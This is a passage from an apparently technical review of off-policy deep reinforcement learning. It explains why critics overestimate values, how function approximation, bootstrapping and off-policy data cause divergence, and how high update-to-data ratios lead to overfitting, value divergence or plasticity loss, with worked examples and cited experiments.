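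The actor picks actions with high estimated values, so the critic's errors at the unseen actions it picks tend to be too high. This makes them more harmful than errors that are equally likely to be too high or too low. Suppose the buffer covers one action well, and the critic correctly values it at 10. Nine untried actions are each worth 8, and the critic's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the nine estimates averages about 11. The actor will choose an untried action 79% of the time, and each time it will get an action worth 2 less. The target at the preceding state then includes the inflated estimate.

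Voelcker and colleagues describe the actor's updates as a kind of adversarial search, because the actor moves towards actions to which the critic assigns high values and nothing keeps it near the stored actions. To test the critic's vulnerability, they searched for small changes to the actor's chosen action that changed the critic's value estimate the most. For at least part of training on simulated humanoid tasks, critics trained only on the buffer were more sensitive to such changes than critics also trained on some data for the current policy's actions.

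Generalisation can inflate values even without noise. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) examines networks like DQN's, which have a separate output for each action. Consecutive states look alike, so a reward that raises $Q(s,a)$ also raises $Q(s',a)$. Action $a$ then looks best at $s'$, the target for $(s,a)$ goes up, and the cycle repeats. If the two values were always equal, replaying a single transition with a reward of 1 would push them towards $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, even if the reward came only once. If $Q(s',a)$ rises faster than $Q(s,a)$, the values can grow without limit.

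### A linear example

The standard example of unlimited growth goes back to John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy in the 1990s, and Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, give a short version of it. The critic has one weight, $w$. It values a stored pair at $w$ and the unseen next pair at $2w$, and the reward is 0. With discount factor 0.99 and step size $\alpha=0.1$, the TD update is

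$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,(0+0.99\times2w-w)=w+0.1\times0.98\,w=1.098\,w$$

Each update raises $w$ by 9.8%, so starting from 1, it passes 11,000 after 100 updates. If there are no rewards, the correct values are all 0, and the critic could represent them perfectly with $w=0$. But from any other starting point, $w$ moves away from 0, because each update that moves the estimate toward its target moves the target almost twice as far.

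The training loss would show this, since the TD error is $0.98w$ and grows with the weight. A target network makes the loss much less informative. If the target is held at $1.98\bar w$, where $\bar w$ is the old weight, then after 50 updates the estimate settles at about $1.975\bar w$ and the squared TD error falls by a factor of more than 30,000, which looks like excellent progress. The algorithm then copies the critic into the target network, and the process repeats from a value nearly twice as high. After ten copies, $w$ has grown about 900-fold. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) notes that target networks slow the divergence in this example but do not stop it.

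Now add the missing transition. From the pair valued at $2w$, the agent receives a reward of 0 and the episode ends, so the target is 0 and the TD error is $-2w$. The value changes by 2 for each unit of $w$, so the gradient carries a factor of 2:

$$w\leftarrow w+0.1\times(-2w)\times2=0.6\,w$$

One update on each transition multiplies $w$ by $1.098\times0.6\approx0.66$, and it shrinks towards the correct value.

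The new transition also has to appear often enough. If the algorithm draws the old transition five times for every draw of the new one, $w$ still shrinks by about 4% per round, but at six to one it grows by about 5%. The new transition has to appear much more often if the second pair leads back to itself instead of ending the episode. Its target is then $1.98w$, its TD error is only $-0.02w$, and each update on it shrinks $w$ by just 0.4%, so it takes at least 24 such updates to undo one update on the old transition. An agent following this policy would collect enough of these transitions, because it would stay in the second state indefinitely. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that $w$ diverges if both states are sampled equally often and the discount factor is high, even though the data include every transition. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example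 with the same transitions and a discount factor of 0.99.

### The deadly triad

In their 2018 textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named this combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the deadly triad. Removing any one of the three from the example stops the runaway growth.

- With a table in place of the shared weight, updating the stored pair leaves the unseen pair's value alone. The stored estimate may end up wrong, but it stops moving.
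- With the observed return of 0 as the target in place of the bootstrapped estimate, $w$ shrinks by 10% per update.
- With data from the current policy, every arrival at the second pair is followed by a transition out of it.

In 1995, Leemon Baird published a six-state example in which five states all lead to the sixth and the training data sample every state equally. The learned weights grow without bound. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts this example with TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon program of the same period that also used function approximation and bootstrapping but learned from its own current play. The survey concludes that any two of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data are safe together. That is a fair summary for linear critics, but there is no such guarantee for neural networks.

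The triad can cause divergence but does not always do so. In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) prove that several linear off-policy methods converge if they use a modified target network together with a penalty on large weights, but only to a regularised solution. In the one-weight example, a penalty of $\eta w^2$ on its own stops the growth only if $\eta$ exceeds 0.98, and a penalty that strong would give an estimate of about 5 when the correct target is 10.

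### Splitting the stability matrix

Voelcker and colleagues extend the analysis to a buffer filled by $n$ collection policies. They assume a linear critic, $Q=\Phi\theta$, where each row of $\Phi$ holds the features of one state-action pair. For collection policy $i$, the diagonal matrix $D_i$ records how often it visits each pair, with later visits discounted. The matrix $P$ gives the probability of each next state, $\Pi_i$ gives the actions that collection policy $i$ would choose there, and $\Pi$ gives the current policy's actions. Apart from a constant factor, the average TD update moves the weights in the direction

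$$\Phi^\top\sum_i D_iR\;-\;\Phi^\top M\,\Phi\,\theta,\qquad M=\sum_i D_i\,(I-\gamma P\Pi)$$

where $R$ holds the rewards. The matrix $M$ decides whether learning is stable. If it is positive definite, meaning that $x^\top Mx>0$ for every nonzero vector $x$, the weights settle at a fixed point, given a small enough step size and no redundant features. Adding and subtracting $\gamma P\Pi_i$ inside the sum gives

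$$M=\underbrace{\sum_i D_i\,(I-\gamma P\Pi_i)}_{\text{on-policy part}}\;+\;\underbrace{\gamma\sum_i D_iP\,(\Pi_i-\Pi)}_{\text{policy difference}}$$

Sutton's 1988 argument shows that the on-policy part is safe. Its off-diagonal entries are zero or negative, so each row sum plus the matching column sum only needs to be positive. A row sum is $1-\gamma$ times the visits to a pair. A column sum is the visits to a pair minus the discounted arrivals there from the previous step. In data that a policy gathered by itself, values used as targets are also trained in proportion, so the discounted arrivals cannot exceed the visits and the column sum is never negative.

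That balance fails once the current policy picks the next action. The policy difference measures the size of this failure and is zero if the policies are identical. A small difference can be tolerated. *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that $M$ remains positive definite if the data distribution is close enough to the current policy's.

The linear example can be extended to put numbers on the split. Suppose the collection policy went from the pair valued at $w$ to an action valued at $0.5w$, after which the episode ended, while the current policy would choose the action valued at $2w$. If the two stored pairs are equally common, the quantity $\Phi^\top M\Phi$ is a single number:

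$$\underbrace{(1-0.99\times0.5)+0.5^2}_{\text{on-policy part: }0.755}\;+\;\underbrace{0.99\times(0.5-2)}_{\text{policy difference: }-1.485}\;=\;-0.73$$

The total is negative, so $w$ grows by 7.3% each time the algorithm applies both updates together. If the critic had valued the unseen action at $0.8w$, the total would be $+0.46$ and $w$ would shrink.

The action is equally unseen in both cases, so the condition on $M$ is sufficient for stability but not necessary. $M$ cannot be positive definite if the current policy chooses a state-action pair that is missing from the buffer. Such a pair has a zero on the diagonal because it is absent from the data, and a negative entry elsewhere in its column because it is used as a target. Stability is then not guaranteed and depends on the features. Even when $M$ is positive definite, the condition guarantees convergence but not accuracy, and it assumes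 a fixed policy.

Neural networks change their features as they learn, and Voelcker and colleagues say that this makes definite statements about stability difficult. A local version of the same reasoning does carry over. Let $k(x,x')$ be the product of the critic's gradients at two state-action pairs, which measures how much an update at one changes the value at the other. To first order, an update on a stored pair $x$ with next pair $x'$ makes its own TD error larger if

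$$\gamma\,k(x',x)>k(x,x)$$

In the example with $w$ and $2w$, the two sides are 1.98 and 1. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) uses this quantity, the neural tangent kernel, to compare network designs before training. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) attributes divergence on fixed datasets to kernel values that are too large between stored state-action pairs and distant ones. Far from the data, a standard network behaves like a linear function, so its values can keep rising towards the extremes of the action range, and the actor then chooses those extreme actions. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within a layer, limits the kernel values between stored and distant pairs, and *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) proves that it reduces off-policy instability.

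### Divergence in practice

Van Hasselt and colleagues looked for the triad's effects in DQN and its variants on 57 Atari games. They ran each of 336 combinations of settings three times on every game. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They called any estimate beyond that limit soft divergence.

No run diverged without bound, but soft divergence was common. Its frequency depended heavily on how the algorithm built its targets. It occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which had no target network. Choosing the next action with a delayed network but evaluating it with the current one reduces overestimation, and this lowered the rate to 33%. Methods that evaluated the action with a delayed network were the most stable. Less bootstrapping also helped. Plain Q-learning soft-diverged in 94% of runs with one-step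 targets, but in 21% when the target included ten steps of real rewards. Sampling transitions with large TD errors more often takes the training data further from the policy's own distribution, and this raised the rate from 52% to 77%.

Many value estimates exceeded a million early in training and then fell back below 100. The same pattern appeared in the one-weight example when the critic had one extra adjustable parameter: the values grew at first, then converged to 0. Runs with soft divergence usually scored worse, but a few with values around 1,000 still played reasonably well, presumably because the ranking of actions had not changed.

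These results from 2018 ruled out the simplest concern, that off-policy deep learning routinely diverges. They do not show that the critics that stayed stable were accurate, since an estimate of 90 for a true value of 5 would have counted as stable. The agents also made only one update every four steps.

The dog-walk experiment by Voelcker and colleagues tests the values more directly, using a critic with modern protections, including an architecture regularised to prevent divergence and targets that used the lower of two estimates. Both parts of the gap were present in the simulator-reset test described earlier, even at a UTD ratio of 1. Adding a small amount of model-generated data for the current policy's actions closed the gap between those actions and the held-out transitions, which suggests that missing actions caused it. Overestimation increased at UTD ratios of 8 and 16.

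The critic never diverged beyond recovery, which Voelcker and colleagues attribute to the steady arrival of new data, but the effects of severe early overestimation took a long time to fade. The test does not measure state shift, but they report that the shift caused no catastrophic failures on the DeepMind Control Suite and warn that it might elsewhere.

### Whether fresh data corrects the errors

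An online agent can correct some of these errors by trying the actions it overrates. In the linear example, trying the unseen action once would supply the transition that makes $w$ shrink. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this corrective feedback and agree that it works in a contextual bandit, where every episode lasts one step and the reward is therefore the whole value. An agent that overrates an action takes it, sees the true value, and lowers its estimate.

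The objection is that, with bootstrapping, visiting a state doesn't necessarily teach the critic that state's true value. The target depends on the critic's value at the next state. If that value is wrong, the agent can visit the current state any number of times, and the critic can fit its target perfectly, without getting any closer to the true value. The error has to be corrected first at the state where it began.

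A tree of seven states illustrates this. The agent starts at the root, moves left or right twice, and receives a reward at one of four leaves. Every episode passes through the root, but a policy that chooses at random reaches each leaf in only a quarter of episodes. The values of the states higher up depend on the leaves' values because the rewards come at the leaves. The critic also shares weights between states, so frequent updates higher up the tree can overwrite a leaf's learned value. Updating the leaves first and then working up to the root gives accurate values in a few passes.

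Kumar and colleagues generalise the example in a theorem. For a family of problems with $2^H$ states, Q-learning needs a number of rounds at least proportional to $\gamma^{-H}$, whether it trains on the latest policy's data or on a replay buffer. This holds even if the critic can represent the optimal values almost perfectly. The bound is exponential in $H$, but it grows slowly when $\gamma$ is close to 1. At $\gamma=0.5$ and $H=20$, $\gamma^{-H}$ is about a million, while at the usual $\gamma=0.99$ it is only 2.7 for $H=100$.

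Experiments by Kumar and colleagues are stronger evidence. They used small problems with known optimal values and gave the critic every possible transition, which ruled out missing data as the explanation. They then weighted the transitions to imitate different sources of data. In the bandit problem, errors shrank fastest at the states the policy visited most until learning had converged. With bootstrapped targets, more visits went with growing errors for long periods. Training only on the latest policy's data could settle on values far from the optimum. Training from a replay buffer got stuck less often, but the error sometimes jumped even when the policy was already close to optimal. *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (Robohub, 2020), the researchers' summary for a general audience, adds that in earlier work Q-learning had done best with a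 uniform distribution over states and actions.

DisCor, short for distribution correction, changes the weights of stored transitions so that training concentrates on those with trustworthy targets. A second network estimates the accumulated error $\Delta$ of the critic at each pair, which is the latest Bellman error plus the discounted error inherited from the next pair:

$$\Delta_k(s,a)=\big|Q_k(s,a)-\mathcal{T}Q_{k-1}(s,a)\big|+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_{k-1}(s',a')\big],\qquad \text{weight}\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{k-1}(s',a')]}{\tau}\right)$$

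Here $\mathcal{T}Q_{k-1}$ is the expected target, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights fall. With $\tau=10$ and $\gamma=0.99$, a transition gets about a sixth as much weight when its next pair has an estimated error of 20 as when that error is 2. Transitions into the end of an episode have no inherited error and get full weight, so learning tends to spread backwards from them, as in the tree.

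Kumar and colleagues added DisCor to SAC and tested it on simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. SAC with DisCor learned faster than plain SAC or reached a higher success rate on most of six single tasks. When one agent learned ten tasks together, its success rate was 50% higher than plain SAC's, and after 500,000 steps it had made progress on seven of the ten, compared with three. On the standard OpenAI Gym tasks, which SAC already handled well, the benefit was small but consistent. These improvements support the claim that bad targets were limiting the critic's learning, at least on harder tasks.

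However, DisCor can only reweight transitions the agent has collected. Its error estimate for an untried action is extrapolated by a network trained with bootstrapping, so it may be too low where the critic is most wrong. If the buffer in the linear example holds only the transition from $w$ to $2w$, $w$ keeps growing whatever positive weight that transition gets, and reweighting cannot help until the agent tries the next action.

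## What too many updates on limited data do

Raising the update-to-data (UTD) ratio gives the critic more gradient steps on the same transitions before new ones arrive to correct it. A moderate increase can speed up learning, but a large one usually lowers returns, and researchers disagree about why. The critic may overfit the few transitions it has, its values may diverge, or its network may lose the ability to learn.

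### Fitted Q-iteration in small problems

Some of the clearest evidence for overfitting comes from the small problems of Fu and colleagues, who could calculate the true error at every state and action. They used fitted Q-iteration (FQI), which computes targets from the current Q-function, fits a network to those fixed targets, and repeats. Their three variants add the complications of real training step by step:

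- Exact-FQI fits every state-action pair to its exact expected target, so it has no sampling error.
- Sampled-FQI fits a limited number of transitions, which it draws from a chosen distribution such as the current policy's.
- Replay-FQI adds new transitions to a buffer at each iteration and fits a sample from the buffer, which makes it similar to DQN.

In Sampled-FQI, more transitions per iteration led to faster learning and better final policies. When all networks were trained on the same recorded series of targets, those with more data also had lower exact Bellman error under the current policy's distribution. The networks differed only in their training data, so overfitting probably explains the higher error of those trained on less.

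Fu and colleagues then varied the number of gradient steps in Replay-FQI while collecting 32 transitions per iteration. With too few steps, the agent learned slowly. With too many, it could learn quickly at first but ended up with lower returns. Intermediate settings did best. When TD3 was trained on Half-Cheetah and Hopper with a buffer of 20,000 transitions, returns also fell as the number of updates per environment step rose. The researchers took this as confirmation that TD3's critics overfit. The TD3 result is weaker evidence than the results from the small problems, because diverging values could also lower returns.

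Early stopping might recover some of the lost performance. Fu and colleagues tested this by running each fit to convergence and then selecting the best intermediate network, judged either by its exact Bellman error or by the return of the policy that always takes its highest-valued action. They called these selection rules oracles because a real agent has neither piece of information. Even with this information, returns improved only modestly, so stopping each fit too late seems to explain a limited part of the problem. However, they selected the best network one iteration at a time and did not search for the best schedule over a whole run.

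On the recorded series of targets, training from the replay buffer gave the lowest exact error under the current policy's distribution. It beat training on the current policy's own transitions, even though the buffer's distribution didn't match that policy. The current-policy error is the sum of the training error, the memorisation part of the gap and the shift part, and a bigger, more varied sample can reduce memorisation by more than the change of policy adds. In an invented example, a critic trained on a few fresh transitions might have values of 0.02, 0.28 and 0 for these three terms, for a total of 0.30, while a critic trained on a large buffer might have 0.08, 0.04 and 0.10, for a total of 0.22.

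Fu and colleagues also found that distribution shift had little correlation with returns. They ran Exact-FQI with different weightings of the state-action pairs and measured how much each weighting changed between successive iterations. Weighting pairs by their Bellman error produced the largest shifts and still performed well. However, Exact-FQI includes every pair in every fit, so it cannot have the missing next action that made $w$ grow in the linear example. The result is evidence that distribution shift does little harm when the data cover every pair, but we can infer little from it about a buffer that lacks some of them.

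### The primacy bias

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether overfitting to a tiny amount of early data could ruin the rest of a training run. They trained SAC on quadruped-run, a DeepMind Control task in which a four-legged robot has to run. The normal agent made one update per environment step. The other agent collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them, and then continued normally, a treatment the researchers called heavy priming. With SAC's usual batch size of 256, heavy priming draws each transition about 256,000 times, a thousand times the average in an ordinary run with one update per step.

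The primed agent did not recover even after almost a million new transitions. Penalising large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, made almost no difference at any of the 11 strengths tested. Nikishin and colleagues named the problem the primacy bias, which they define as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

Nobody would train an agent like this in practice, but high UTD ratios had a similar effect in ordinary training. The researchers ran SAC on ten DeepMind Control tasks and averaged the middle half of the scores, which can reach about 1,000:

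| Updates per environment step | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 500 |
| 9 | 459 |
| 32 | 301 |
| 128 | 149 |
| 256 | 39 |

At a replay ratio of 32, periodically resetting the networks while keeping the buffer raised the score from 301 to 651, so the collected data must have been good enough to train much better policies.

In another experiment, Nikishin and colleagues trained SAC on quadruped-run at a ratio of 9, where it performed poorly. They then gave its buffer to a newly initialised agent with the same settings, which improved quickly and approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected useful data but couldn't learn from it.

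This experiment rules out bad data as the main cause, but it cannot show what went wrong inside the first agent. A fresh network has no memorised transitions, inflated values or degraded features. It also starts with a large and varied buffer, so it skips the early phase in which a critic has only a few transitions to train on. We would therefore expect it to succeed under any of the three explanations.

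Nikishin and colleagues did not measure held-out TD error, and some of their examples look more like divergence than overfitting. When they trained DrQ, an algorithm that learns from images, to make a simulated walker stand up, the critic's values diverged in one run and had not returned to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps. In another run, on a task with rare rewards, the critic collapsed to a useless solution even though about 2% of the stored episodes reached the goal.

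### Controlling for other causes

Li and colleagues tried to eliminate the competing explanations one at a time. They trained SAC at update-to-data ratios of 1, 3, 9 and 20. They focused on fish-swim, where a simulated fish has to reach a target, because high ratios hurt performance most on that task. In ordinary online training, returns fell as the ratio rose.

An agent with a poor policy collects poor data, so the researchers trained all the agents they compared on the same data. They recorded the transitions from one run of a SAC agent that performed well, then fed them to new agents in the original order, as if those agents were collecting them. The set-up comes from the tandem experiments, in which one agent learns passively from another's experience. The new agents' returns still fell at higher update-to-data ratios.

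The recorded data changed over time as the original agent improved, which might have explained why higher update-to-data ratios led to worse returns. To test this, Li and colleagues shuffled the transitions before feeding them in, so the dataset still grew gradually but its early and late parts had the same distribution. Higher ratios still led to worse returns.

The new agents in both experiments with recorded data could not correct an overrated action by trying it, which complicates the results. High ratios can evidently do harm without poor data collection, but learning passively may add a problem that online agents have to a lesser degree.

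Next, Li and colleagues looked for overestimation at unseen actions. They compared the critic's average value for the actions its policy would choose with its average value for the recorded actions in the same states:

$$\Delta Q=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big]$$

On some tasks, this gap was related to performance. But on fish-swim, it stayed about the same while returns fell, so unseen actions could not be the full explanation. The gap also misses overestimation that affects the chosen and recorded actions equally. If the critic overrates both by 1,000, for example, the gap does not change.

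Held-out TD error followed the failures more closely. On fish-swim, it increased with the number of updates per step, while training TD error decreased except at 20 updates per step. Lower training error with higher held-out error is the usual sign of overfitting. But a critic that only memorised its data should have fitted it best with the most updates, so something else may have been interfering with training at 20 updates per step.

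The researchers compared the possible indicators by using each one to choose among the four ratios, then ranking the choice by the agent's return. A rank of 1 is best, and random choices would average 2.5. The last column shows the average rank for the six tasks other than fish-swim, which follows by subtraction if all seven tasks have equal weight.

| Indicator used to choose the ratio | Fish-swim | All seven tasks | Other six tasks |
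|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out TD error | 1.36 | 1.61 | 1.65 |
| Training TD error | 2.44 | 1.70 | 1.58 |
| Overestimation relative to actual returns | 2.22 | 1.70 | 1.61 |
| Value gap between chosen and recorded actions | 2.28 | 1.82 | 1.74 |

On fish-swim, held-out error was much better than the other indicators, which did little better than chance. Its advantage across all seven tasks was small and disappears without fish-swim. The standard errors for the seven-task averages are about 0.05, so the differences among the best three indicators on the other six tasks are probably noise. Always choosing a ratio of 1 would also have done well, because that ratio gave the best results on five of the seven tasks with shuffled data. An indicator that tended to favour the lowest ratio would therefore rank well even if it contained no other information about the critic.

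Li and colleagues call high held-out TD error the main culprit behind the failures at high update-to-data ratios, but they are more cautious about what causes the error. They repeat that the metric does not prove overfitting, and add that unseen actions may cause part of what looks like overfitting or occur alongside actual overfitting. In the rankings, high held-out error tends to accompany failure, clearly on fish-swim and less clearly on the other tasks, but this does not show that it causes the failure.

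### Telling the explanations apart

Diverging values can also raise held-out TD error, because inflated targets tend to make the errors larger on any data. Held-out error alone therefore cannot separate overfitting from divergence. The explanations do make different predictions about other measurements:

| Explanation | TD error on training data | Values of stored actions | Fitting new targets |
|---|---|---|---|
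| Overfitting | Low, with a higher held-out error | No runaway growth | Still possible |
| Value divergence | Grows along with the values | Far above any possible return | Slow until the values come back down |
| Plasticity loss | Stays high when the targets change | May be normal | Difficult, even with good data |

These predictions assume that each problem occurs alone, but in a real run one can lead to another. A critic that has seen few actions may overestimate the value of the others. Those overestimates may spread through its targets, and training on huge targets may leave the network hard to retrain.

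### Value divergence

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024), Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues argue that divergence is a major cause of what Nikishin and colleagues attributed to overfitting. Hussing and colleagues repeated the priming experiment on finger-spin, a simple task in which a simulated finger spins an object. SAC collected 1,000 random transitions and then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them.

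The critic's values for the stored actions started out reasonable and later grew enormously. Longer priming led to larger values and lower returns. Many runs still learned, but only after a long delay in which new data brought the values down. In other runs, the values suddenly dropped from very high to very low, and the critic's internal features collapsed into fewer dimensions. Some of those agents recovered and others got stuck.

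These results show that extreme priming can delay learning for a long time without making it impossible. They do not directly contradict the permanent failure that Nikishin and colleagues saw, because the tasks were different and the agents in the newer experiment had ten times as many transitions during priming.

Hussing and colleagues reason that an agent that had merely overfitted its early data would have correct values for that data, but the critics they trained had badly wrong ones. This argument is not quite sufficient, because a critic can match every stored target and still have the wrong values, as in the earlier two-state example.

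Their measurements of the training loss are more persuasive. They trained SAC on humanoid-run at a ratio of 32 with five random seeds. Values diverged at unpredictable times, not just early in training, and the critic's loss on its own training data rose with them, whereas ordinary overfitting would have made that loss low. The timing also led them to suspect that the cause was poor coverage of states and actions, not simply a shortage of experience at the start.

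To test whether unseen actions start the divergence, they added a term to the actor's loss during priming that kept its actions close to those in the buffer. The values still grew, but much less. The researchers suggest that overestimated actions trigger large gradients and that the Adam optimiser, which carries over information from past gradients, amplifies the effect. Adam's running average of squared gradients rose along with the values, but this correlation does not show which caused the other. Nikishin and colleagues had found that resetting the optimiser but not the network made almost no difference. The optimiser could still be an initial cause, because the inflated values would remain in the network's weights after the reset.

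The most informative test used a small change to the critic. Before the last layer, Hussing and colleagues divided the feature vector $f(s,a)$ by its length:

$$Q_\theta(s,a)=w^\top\frac{f(s,a)}{\lVert f(s,a)\rVert_2}$$

The features now have length 1, so the value cannot exceed the length of $w$, the last layer's weights. Large values are still possible, but only if those weights are large. After 100,000 priming updates, the modified agent began learning immediately and its values had a sensible scale. Preventing divergence was therefore enough to undo the damage from priming on this task, even though the critic had reused the same 1,000 transitions just as heavily.

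Normalisation also helped in ordinary training. On a set of DeepMind Control tasks, normalised SAC at a ratio of 8 performed about as well as SAC with resets at a ratio of 32. But the normalised version's scores fell slightly when its ratio rose from 8 to 32. Resetting only the actor recovered much of that drop, and resetting the critic as well helped further. Hussing and colleagues accept that divergence may not be the only problem and suggest limited exploration as another.

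Li and colleagues had used the same normalisation in all their diagnostic agents except one that already had layer normalisation. High ratios still did serious damage on fish-swim. This is some of the best evidence that high ratios can harm a critic without runaway values, though it isn't conclusive because $w$ can still grow. However, choosing ratios by the amount of overestimation worked little better than chance on that task, so divergence is an unlikely explanation for the failures there.

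Similarly, Fu and colleagues found that smaller samples led to higher exact error on small problems, even though divergence occurred in only 0.9% of their experiments with function approximation. Nikishin and colleagues also trained SPR, an Atari algorithm descended from DQN, and observed low losses and large weights at high replay ratios, which they suggest might be symptoms of overfitting. Hussing and colleagues instead saw high losses in SAC on humanoid-run, so the main problem may differ between algorithms and tasks.

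Normalising the critic does not always prevent its Q-values from becoming biased. CrossQ, which uses batch normalisation to rescale activations with statistics from each batch, learns efficiently at an update-to-data ratio of 1. But when Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025) raised the ratio in *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization*, they found that the bias in its Q-values could explode.

### Plasticity loss

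A network loses plasticity when long training makes it less able to fit new targets. Researchers often look for this indirectly. They count dormant units, whose outputs stay close to zero, or measure the effective rank of the features, roughly the number of independent directions the features use. A network with many dormant units or a low rank has less capacity for learning something new.

Plasticity loss and overfitting are easy to confuse because early overfitting may cause plasticity loss. *The Courage to Stop* (2025) interprets the primacy bias as a rapid loss of plasticity caused by overfitting to noisy early data. In its experiments with TD3, learning slowed as the UTD ratio rose, which the paper attributes to TD3 fitting the Q-function inaccurately. Plasticity loss, overfitting and inaccurate Q-function fitting could each explain the slower learning. *R2R2* describes degradation of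 the critic's internal representation as a separate problem that has received less attention than unstable values.

Plasticity loss can occur without a replay buffer. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) study it in PPO, which doesn't keep old data. They note that many measurements correlate with plasticity loss but that nobody has clearly identified its causes. Signs of plasticity loss in an off-policy critic are therefore not enough to show that it has overfitted old data.

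The fish-swim results help distinguish overfitting from a lost ability to fit targets. As the update-to-data ratio rose from 1 to 9, training error fell while held-out error rose. If the critic had mainly lost the ability to fit its targets, its training error should have risen too. The comparison is imperfect because each critic computes its own targets, and some may be easier to fit than others.

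### Measuring plasticity directly

In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) measured the critic's values and its ability to learn. They trained SAC for a million steps on three DeepMind Control tasks at ratios of 1, 4 and 8, and added different amounts of noise to the agent's observations or actions. Noise is useful here because a critic that relies too much on early samples should have more trouble averaging it out.

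To test plasticity, they took the critic's current predictions, added a random offset to each, and trained the network on the results for a fixed number of steps. Plasticity is the fraction of the initial loss that this training removes:

$$P=\frac{L_{\text{before}}-L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

Each offset is the sine of a random angle, so the initial mean squared loss is about 0.5 whatever the critic has learned. If training reduces it to 0.1, the plasticity is 0.8. This measure is more direct than a count of dormant units because it tests whether the network can still learn.

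The results depended on the task:

- On quadruped-run, most of the runs that failed to beat a random policy had a severe loss of plasticity. At a ratio of 4 with strong observation noise, the values of plain SAC also diverged.
- On humanoid-walk, many agents failed under strong noise with only a mild loss of plasticity and without comparable overestimation. Some failed without any noise.
- On walker-run, the easiest task, observation noise increased plasticity on average, and agents with more plasticity did slightly worse.

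Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that divergence causes the most drastic failures, while plasticity loss and overfitting to early samples tend to cause gradual declines. The value measurements on quadruped-run support the claim about divergence. The evidence for gradual harm from overfitting is less direct, because they did not measure held-out error.

Bordne and Biedenkapp's plasticity score may also partly reflect divergence. A critic whose values have reached the thousands needs very fine adjustments to fit offsets no larger than 1, so it may fail because of the scale of its output. They treat divergence as one possible cause of plasticity loss. On quadruped-run, the diverging values may have caused the low plasticity, rather than it being a separate problem. The failures on humanoid-walk are harder to attribute to either divergence or plasticity loss.

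### Predicting which runs will diverge

A larger set of experiments separated dormant units from growing Q-values. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) did 612 runs of SAC and TD3 on five MuJoCo tasks, at update-to-data ratios from 2 to 16. They used wide critics without normalisation because these diverge often enough to study. An automatic check stopped a run when the critic's loss exceeded 100 million or its average absolute Q-value exceeded 1 million.

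On Half-Cheetah at a ratio of 16, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant and its effective rank had fallen sharply. But returns kept rising through 60,000 steps, and the values stayed in the hundreds. The dormant units evidently did not prevent learning, though they may have slowed it, because runs with periodic critic resets ended with higher returns in all six paired comparisons.

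At a ratio of 4, the check stopped 31 of 64 SAC runs on Walker2d and 11 of 32 on Ant within 80,000 steps. Bu and colleagues tested which early measurements could predict, at step 15,000, whether a run would later diverge. They scored each measurement by the probability that it would rank a diverging run above a non-diverging one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Measurement at step 15,000 | Walker2d | Ant |
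|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of the critic's values | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Fall in effective rank after learning starts | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Dormant units gave no useful warning of divergence, which is evidence against using them as a general measure of a failing critic. On Walker2d, falling rank predicted divergence about as well as growing values did. Rank usually began to fall at about the same time as values began to grow, so these runs cannot show that either is harmless without the other.

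Rapid early value growth was a sign that a run would diverge, but it did not explain why some surviving agents learned better than others. The check for divergence responds to an exploding loss or exploding values, so early value growth is an early stage of the event it predicts. Early value growth was only weakly correlated (0.14) with the best return that a Walker2d run reached. No Ant run at this ratio reached a positive return, whether or not it diverged.

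Bu and colleagues used layer normalisation to test what happens without divergence. In 32 pairs of new Walker2d runs with matched seeds, the divergence check stopped 17 of the plain critics and none of the normalised ones. Normalisation also kept the rank high and nearly eliminated dormant units. But in the 15 pairs where neither critic diverged, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without it. Preventing divergence and keeping the units active were not enough to produce a good policy within 80,000 steps. They did not measure held-out TD error, so their results cannot show whether overfitting contributed to the difference.

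Runs diverged much more often with larger networks and batches. The wide critics had 2,048 units per layer and trained on batches of 2,048, and all ten of their runs on Walker2d at a ratio of 16 diverged within 30,000 steps. With the standard 256 units and batches of 256, none of 24 runs diverged within 40,000 steps.

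## How batch size and network size affect overfitting

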